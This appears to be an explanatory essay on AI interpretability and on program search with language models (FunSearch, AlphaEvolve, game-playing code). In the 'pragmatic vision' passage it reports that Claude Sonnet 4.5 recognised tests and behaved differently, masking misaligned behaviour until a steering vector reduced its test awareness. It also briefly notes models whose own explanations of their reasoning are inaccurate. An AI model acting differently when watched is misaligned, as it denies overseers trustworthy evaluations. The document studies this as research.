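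4. They tested all of a model's programs on every head and gave each head the one that fitted best.

The score is the overlap between the real and predicted tables:

`overlap = sum of the smaller values / sum of the larger values`

Suppose a head gives one token 0.7 of its attention and another 0.3, while the program predicts 1 and 0. Taking the smaller value for each token gives a total of 0.7, and taking the larger gives 1.3. The overlap is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or about 0.54, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

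In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the last step raised the average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67, and 99.9% of the heads ended up with a program that Claude had written for a different head. Claude was apparently not very good at describing a particular head, but it produced a useful set of common patterns.

An earlier stage of the project, *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, includes a very short program of this kind. With simpler variable names, its core is

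`A = np.zeros((n, n))`

`for i in range(1, n-1): A[i, i+1] = 1`

`A[0, 0] = 1`

`A[n-1, 0] = 1`

The first line makes a grid of zeros for the n tokens. The loop makes each word attend only to the next token, so in "the dog sleeps", "the" attends to "dog" and "dog" attends to "sleeps". The last two lines make the markers at the start and end of the sentence both attend to the start marker. This pattern is possible in BERT, an older model that reads whole sentences at once, but not in models like GPT-2, whose heads can attend only to earlier text.

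Another program on the same page links words that are grammatically connected, such as a verb and its subject. It gets the grammar from spaCy, a software library whose parser is a trained network, so a readable program may still depend on a network's unreadable weights.

### How much the programs explain

The final collection has 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion weights. BERT's heads were the hardest to imitate. For the other three models, the average overlap was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, though the paper's figures for the same model differ by up to 0.08.

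Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into those three models, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by over 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. With 30–40% of their heads replaced, the models did about as well as before on six question-answering tests.

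However, the researchers also tried deleting the same heads instead of replacing them. On the question-answering tests, this worked about as well as using the programs until they had removed roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend almost entirely to the first token and seem to contribute very little. Replacing such a head with a program explains very little about the model, so "a quarter of the heads" overstates how much of it has become readable.

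Perplexity gives better evidence. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, replacing heads with programs always did less damage than deleting them, which means the programs preserved something the models use. In TinyLlama, programs had no advantage until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. But the researchers measured perplexity on the same kind of stories they had used to create the programs. Each question-answering test also had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

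### Finding features to use as variables

Attention programs can refer to words, but most of a language model's calculation uses internal activity that has no names. Researchers therefore look for features that could serve as named variables. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity x as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x:

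`f = ReLU(E·x + b)`

`x′ = D·f`

E and D are grids of weights, and D contains one direction for each feature. Training minimises

`loss = |x − x′|² + λ × (sum of f)`

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets how strongly.

The triangle of features A, B and C from the toy model of superposition is an example. If the model's activity is (1, 0), an autoencoder that has learned the three directions converts those two numbers into three feature values, 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

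But suppose A and B always occur together, which makes the activity (0.5, 0.87). With λ at 0.1, using both features adds a penalty of 0.2. A single new feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) adds a penalty of 0.1 and rebuilds the activity equally well. Training therefore tends to produce the combined feature, even if the model processes A and B separately. The features depend on the penalty as well as on the model.

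Larger autoencoders also tend to split concepts into narrower ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. A narrow feature can also take over part of a broader one, so that the broader feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

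An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computes later features from earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts what the neuron blocks add to the residual stream. Each of its features reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's block and every later block. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

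When the researchers replaced all the neuron blocks in a smaller test model with a transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for half the prompts in a set that excluded easy ones. The transcoder's features also scored much better than neurons on the researchers' interpretability measures. Cammarata's later estimates are much more favourable to neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their method works with neurons too.

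### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one token of output for one prompt. The researchers build it as follows:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features. They also record where each head attends and the divisors used in layer normalisation, and hold these fixed.
2. They add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the real neuron blocks and the transcoder's imitation. The totals then match the original model exactly.
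3. They draw arrows between features. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activity times the weight that connects it to the second.
4. They remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer.
5. They group similar features, give the groups names, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

For example, if one feature has an activity of 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to a later feature. If another has an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.3, it contributes −0.6. The total is 1.4, and the later feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. The contributions can be added like this because step 1 fixed everything that would otherwise have made the connections depend on the features' values.

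The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Removing the weak ones typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces what the graph explains by about 20%. The smaller graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers simplify it further by hand before publishing a diagram.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 from 36 + 59. They also asked Claude how it had done the sum. It described the method taught in school, but the graph shows a different one:

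| Part of the sum | Claude's explanation | Mechanism in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so carry the 1 | A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates "the sum ends in 5" |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92" |
| Answer | 95 | The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" together favour 95 |

The two paths run in parallel. One gives a rough estimate, 92, and the other gives the last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest is 85. This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the right answer, and the model never has to carry a 1.

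Claude's explanation is correct arithmetic, but it doesn't describe how Claude computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately, as gradient descent adjusted its weights to produce correct answers.

The feature for "6 plus 9" is necessary because a single step can't recognise a sum in general. The input to a feature is one number that depends on the first digit plus another that depends on the second. Therefore

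`input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)`

since both sides add up the same four numbers. If a feature responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one input on the right must be positive too. (This takes the threshold to be zero, but the same argument works for any threshold.) A feature for "the digits add up to 5" would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model gets around this by first recognising particular pairs of digits, like a child who has memorised a table, and then combining the results.

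To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6 in the original model. Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, consistent with two separate paths. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the graph is better at predicting which path will be disrupted than what the exact wrong answer will be.

The same "6 plus 9" feature also appears in text with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. The feature works like a subroutine, a piece of code that several parts of a program use.

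### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. Even in these examples, the graphs show only a small part of what the model does.

Some of the rest of the computation is in the error nodes. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and nobody can interpret that part or trace where it came from. This matters most for unusual prompts. When someone asked Claude in scrambled letters for a program to search for passwords, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the request as harmful.

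The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from the earlier mention, but not why a head attended to it, which is the interesting part of an induction head. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows Claude copying the letter B, but not how it identified B as the right answer. Programs like those of Hayes and colleagues predict where heads attend, but they use only the text, so they don't show which features made a head attend there.

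The graph also omits inactive features. Claude has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question mentions a familiar name. To explain why Claude invented an answer, researchers have to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, so they must add those features to the graph themselves.

Each graph is valid only for its own prompt, because a different prompt has different attention patterns and errors. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed weights between features, which apply to every prompt, but interference made many of those connections meaningless. The weights were much easier to interpret when they looked only at features involved in addition. Even for a single prompt, the graph may not behave like the model. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

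### The case against looking for mechanisms

Two months after Anthropic published these studies, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole project is mistaken. They see large networks as complex systems, like the weather and the mind. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons instead of trying to take the system apart.

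They also argue that a description short enough for a person to keep in mind is probably too short to capture everything a leading model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of a terabyte. If a description that short were enough, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary could still cover the typical cases, but much of the model's size goes to handling exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

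The third argument is the field's record:

- A 2020 study found that some maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image network barely changed when researchers randomised its layers.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another set of texts.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
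- Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The argument from length is a convincing reason not to expect a one-paragraph summary of a whole model, but people may need to read only one part at a time, as with an operating system or Cyc. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reply that a network may not have separate parts that make sense to people, but the addition graph shows that it sometimes does. Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. Anthropic's scrambled request is a good example, because the method failed on the kind of input that a safety researcher would want to understand.

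### The pragmatic vision

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view of the evidence but drew a milder conclusion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers continue to study models' internal activity but show that doing so helps with concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that somebody has hidden in a model. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

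The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity. The researchers say in hindsight that they learned little from those scores, because nobody knew how small the error needed to be. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows about a person.

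The team's main example shows what partial understanding can already do. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and it behaved accordingly. Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, which one can calculate by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another:

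`v = activity(prompt that looks like a test) − activity(prompt that doesn't)`

Subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activity during the tests made the model less likely to treat them as tests, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

So the 0% was misleading, and the researchers found this out without knowing how the model recognises a test or chooses what to do. Their best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, which sparse autoencoders did not beat. But the correction was only partial, so 8% isn't necessarily the true rate. Changing a model's activity can also have side effects, and Nanda's team considers it a core difficulty to show that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test.

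Steering works on a pattern across many neurons, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. So the two sides agree on more than a reader would expect from their titles, although Nanda's team wants ambitious work to continue.

### The ambitious vision

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of sparse models, gave a personal defence of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares current practice to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, each a small and possibly misleading clue. With a proper debugger, a programmer can stop the program and inspect everything, and often sees at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects methods that work for unknown reasons to fail without warning when models change.

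Gao's main evidence is that explanations are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 works out which person a sentence refers to. The circuit they described had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and their explanation left out the neurons. OpenAI's sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with circuits of about six channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is imperfect, because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one. The bracket circuit is probably stronger evidence, because it predicted mistakes that nobody had seen.

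He acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can think of. He sees this as an advantage because it provides a clear measure of progress. But ARC also failed to fully explain a network of 432 weights, and a sceptic could take both results as signs that the goal is out of reach.

A critic replying to Gao's essay questions whether the goal makes sense. A model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to know all of it. A person could instead answer one question at a time, but to be certain of an answer they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could change it. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may take over its work, which makes the disabled part look unimportant. If the ambitious side settles for explanations that are only more reliable than those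 from other methods, the critic sees little difference between it and the pragmatic side.

Another reply is that developers who use a steering vector or a similar signal to decide which models to keep will tend to select models in which the signal looks good, including some that hide the problem better. Someone who understands the cause of the problem can correct it directly and may be harder to fool. This is a good reason to continue some ambitious research, even if the pragmatic approach gives better results today. But it depends on researchers reaching full understanding before developers need it, and Nanda's team prefers work that proves useful within about ten years.

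### Handing the work to AI

Automation could let researchers explain more of a model. A researcher needed about a day to explain each circuit in OpenAI's sparse models. The 1,664 attention programs cost about $150 in total, or 9 cents each, although predicting where a head attends is a much smaller task than explaining a circuit. AI agents have since begun running their own experiments, including on neurons in the November 2026 study by Tigges and colleagues.

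*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey published that month, treats automated interpretability as one of six main directions for the field and discusses guardrails for it. One reason for caution is that even labels written by people can be plausible but wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They found the mistake by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no comparable complete set of inputs for testing a feature related to refusals or deception.

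*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what the model is doing, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 illustrates. Automated explanations therefore need tests that don't rely on another model's opinion, and these are easier to design when the explanations are written as code.

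## Program search: learning systems that write code

People can also use an opaque model to search for a program, then run the program without the model. CORELS worked a little like this, because a computer learned its rules and stored them as text. In newer systems, a language model writes ordinary code. This code only has to score well, so it doesn't have to reproduce a network's mistakes, unlike the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from trained transformers.

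### Write, run, keep the best

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which works as follows:

1. A person writes a program with one function left to improve, and a scorer that measures how good the program's answers are.
2. The system picks two of the better versions so far, favouring short ones, and shows them to a language model.
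3. The model writes a new version.
4. The scorer runs it. The system discards versions that crash, take too long or give invalid answers, and stores the rest with their scores.
5. The system returns to step 2, about a million times in all.

The language model can be wrong most of the time, because the scorer filters out its mistakes. The researchers think the model used little knowledge of the problems and mainly supplied a variety of valid programs, with an occasional good idea.

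One of the problems was bin packing. Items arrive one at a time, and the program has to fit them into as few bins as possible. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest bin that can still take it. One of FunSearch's programs instead gives each bin a score and picks the highest. For an item of size s and a bin with room r, the score is

`1000 − r × (r − s)`

but for the fullest bin that can take the item, it is

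`(1000 − r × (r − s)) × s − (r − s)⁴`

Suppose the item has size 30. If one bin has room for 32 and the other for 60, the fuller bin scores 28,064 and the emptier one −800, so the item goes in the fuller bin, as it would under best fit. If the bins have room for 50 and 60, the fuller one scores −160,000 and the emptier one still scores −800, so the item goes in the emptier bin. The program uses the fullest bin only when the fit is tight, which avoids leaving gaps too small to fill.

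On the largest problems in a standard benchmark, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more than the same minimum. FunSearch had found its rule using only problems as small as those in the benchmark's smallest set.

### An idea that came out of the code

FunSearch was also used to search for large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. Each point has n coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. For n = 8, the largest previously known cap set had 496 points. FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512.

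Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow with n. A program for a related problem raised the known lower bound on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the code, they noticed that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They checked the result and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They then searched only for solutions with this symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so the search could handle more coordinates, and it raised the bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the lower bound remained far below the known upper bound of 2.756.

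Here, the researchers could state the idea in a sentence and build it into the next search, whereas Schut and colleagues could teach AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters only through examples.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more powerful successor to FunSearch. The system uses the same loop, but it can change hundreds of lines instead of 10 to 20, work in any programming language, and spend hours testing one version. It needs thousands of attempts instead of millions because its language models are better.

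One of its programs helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run each new job. A machine that has run out of processors can't take more jobs, so any memory it still has free goes to waste. With shorter variable names, the rule is

`c = required.cpu / free.cpu`

`m = required.mem / free.mem`

`score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)`

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other goals. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory:

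| Machine | Free now | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| B | 5 processors, 80 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 | 1 processor, 64 GB |
| C | 16 processors, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 12 processors, 48 GB |

Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with one processor and a lot of memory that few jobs could use. The last two terms of the formula produce this ranking, since they add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ. Between the two balanced machines, the rule prefers the emptier one, the opposite of best fit. A reviewer can also see that a job requiring no memory would make the program divide by zero.

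Google tested the rule in a simulation of its data centres, including on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it in all of them. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning to train a network for this choice. Novikov and colleagues preferred the program because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They were judging their own system, but the table supports their claim about interpretability, since anyone can work out its scores by hand. The rule is also safe to try because other code has already checked that every machine on the list can run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit.

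### Programs that play games

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Writing policies as programs is an older idea. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) mentions a method from 2018 that produced decision trees simple enough to verify formally. Language models have made such programs much easier to find.

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, write Python programs for 16 one-player games, including 2048 and blackjack. It revised each program about 89 times on average. The finished programs played without a language model and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three, so the programs' higher average came from larger margins. The difference is small, GPT-5.2 played each game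 only five times, and stronger models have since come out. The programs' cost advantage is clearer, since running them cost almost nothing, while running GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640.

Two-player games are harder because a good move depends on the opponent's replies. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, divided the work much as Stockfish does. A language model writes the rules of the game as a Python program, called a world model, and a standard search algorithm uses it to look ahead. The model can also write a function that evaluates positions. To check the rules, the system plays random games and turns every move into a test. If a test fails, the language model receives the error and repairs the code. In nine of ten games, this method did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. The researchers had invented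 four of the ten games.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), programs of this kind beat the language model that had written them by 29 to 1 at Connect Four. The study's experiments cost about $2 in total. But the tests cover only what happened in the sample games. If nobody castled in a set of chess games, a program with a faulty castling rule could pass every test, and the search would then plan around moves that don't exist.

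Later work in 2026 extended the method in two directions:

- Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used program search to improve the search algorithm itself. They tested the results on more than 400 games against 15 established algorithms, and their most consistent program ranked first in all four groups of tests.
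- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPILOT*, dealt with games that move too fast for a language model to choose every action. The model writes a controller that keeps playing until some chosen event wakes the model again. In one shooting game, the system lost three times before a controller took over and won.

### When a score can be trusted

Program search needs a score that is quick to compute and rewards partial progress. If the scheduling simulator had returned only "perfect" or "not perfect", nearly every version would have failed, and the search could not have ranked the failures by how close they came.

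The score also has to measure the right thing. Li and colleagues' system automatically checks that card-game programs don't cheat by looking at the opponent's hidden cards. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. Two of the systems produced programs with better public scores but worse results on hidden tests on at least 30% of the programming-contest problems checked. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests and another lost 1,610.

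Much of the search was also less inventive than the results suggest. The most common kind of edit only changed numbers in the code, and about 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to help.

People therefore often have to clean up the winning program. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) removed parts of the evolved code to see which ones helped on new games, and kept only those. Researchers ablate networks in the same way, but here each part is code they can read.

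### Why networks still handle images and language

Even with a good score to guide it, program search can't succeed if no program of manageable length does the job. In one of FunSearch's mathematical results, a program of only a few lines generates a set of 237,984 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suspect that most problems people care about have enough structure to be solved by short programs like this one, but that seems to be wrong for images and language.

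The obstacle is probably program length rather than the lack of a good score, since accuracy on a million labelled photographs and prediction error on text are both good scores. A program of 500 lines with 40 characters each takes up 20 kilobytes, about a millionth of the space that the 7B language model's weights need. Those weights surely contain some waste, but a short program can't hold millions of separate facts about balloons, barns and black tyres, and even Cyc's 30 million assertions weren't enough.

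Gradient descent also learns more from each example. It calculates a slope for every one of a model's billions of weights, while a program's scorer returns one or a few numbers, perhaps with an error message. The language model writing the program then has to guess which line to change. Researchers can let an algorithm tune the numbers in a program, though a program with billions of numbers tuned on examples would be a trained network. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) points out that tuning can't supply a mechanism that the program lacks.

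A short program for vision may still exist, but for now researchers combine code with learned networks. In *Code World Model* (2026), a language model uses code to track the state of a virtual world, and a video network turns that state into realistic images. A person can inspect and correct the state, but not how the network draws it.

AlphaEvolve often improves networks instead of replacing them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in its first year the system raised the share of power-grid problems for which a trained network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%, and doubled the training speed of a large transformer at the payments company Klarna. The code that defines and trains a network is short enough to search, even when the function the network learns is too long.

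### Naur's objection

So far, "code" has meant a few lines that someone reads. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that a program's text is a by-product and that what matters is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory.

His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One team wrote it, and a second team had to extend it, using the full program text, notes on the design, and the first team's advice. In several important cases, the second team still proposed awkward additions that would have ruined the design, although the existing structure already provided what they needed and the documentation discussed this at length. The first team saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over without the first team's help. After about ten years, the original design was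 still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

Naur argued that programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to change it, and that the text alone doesn't enable others to do this. In his view, a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it continues to run. He thought it was strictly impossible to recover the theory from the documentation alone, and that a new team should usually start again.

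By this definition, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was never alive, because nobody understood it before it existed. Yet people can answer at least some of Naur's questions about it:

- **How does it relate to the world?** This is easy to answer, although the names could mislead a reader. The original code calls c and m `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. "Residual" usually means what is left over, but these are the shares that the job would use. As Wentworth warned about large programs, a name is no guarantee of what a variable holds.
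- **Why is it the way it is?** We can explain why imbalance lowers the score. But we can't tell from the code why all four terms count equally, or why preferring emptier machines suits Google's jobs. The best answer is that this version did well in the simulator.
- **How should somebody change it?** If jobs also needed graphics processors, an engineer could add a third share and compare it with the other two. Nobody would know whether that was a good rule without running the simulator again.

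Naur's claim of impossibility is too strong for small programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues recovered a mathematical idea from code that had no human author, although the same code contains numbers such as 0.98 and 6.3 for no obvious reason. Naur's examples were much larger, including a factory-monitoring system with about 200,000 lines of code. Even programmers with documentation and training regularly needed help from those who had worked on that system for years.

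Naur's argument that only people can hold the theory is weak when applied to a language model. He thought nobody could reduce the necessary sense of similarity to rules, but a language model learned from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A better, practical objection comes from a study by the software vendor DesignVerse, which Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*. On older systems, AI agents working without extra management used a firm's existing code less than 60% of the time. Naur's second team also failed to use what the existing code provided. DesignVerse may benefit from this finding, so it needs independent confirmation.

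### Who reads the code now?

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was writing 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers have to approve this code before it is added. The share is probably lower elsewhere. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025.

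Reviewers can approve code without understanding it. If a team's output doubles and its reviewers work the same hours, they must either spend half as long on each line or let the work pile up. Both may be happening. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which checking had not kept pace with AI-written code. A study of more than 700 software firms found that AI agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software the firms released. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) connects this to a bottleneck in human review.

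These findings are only indirect evidence about understanding, since a team might release software slowly because its reviewers are careful. A direct test would be to ask developers to explain the code they approved, or to predict what a change would do, as Naur's first team could.

### Code that nobody has read

Suppose a language model writes a program of 200,000 lines and nobody reads it. It still has several advantages over a file of weights.

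Developers can test the parts of a program separately. In a chess program, they can give one position to the function that lists legal moves and compare the result with the rulebook. They can also run a single layer of a neural network, but they usually don't know what its output should be.

They can also see exactly what changed between two versions of a program, unlike with a retrained network. AlphaEvolve usually proposes a small edit that shows the old lines next to the new ones. It removed some unnecessary bits from the design of a Google chip by making the change in the language hardware engineers already use, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct.

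When a program goes wrong, developers can search its code for every line that mentions memory, read those lines and change one of them. They can therefore put off reading the code until they need to, and then read only the part that failed. Editing a network takes far more work, because researchers first have to find which weights are involved.

These advantages depend on how the program is written. In Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical tasks, the best programs were typically 1.3 times as long as the starting program but contained 1.7 times as many numbers. If this went far enough, the program would become a long list of unexplained constants, and searching or comparing it would be little more useful than searching or comparing weights. Developers can prevent some of this by including simplicity in the score, which AlphaEvolve allows. FunSearch does this indirectly by favouring short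 programs.

Testing still misses errors in cases that nobody thought to test, and if nobody notices a failure, nobody has a reason to read the code. An error in a scheduling rule might waste some memory, but an error in unread code that controls a vehicle or approves payments could do serious harm before anyone looked at the code.
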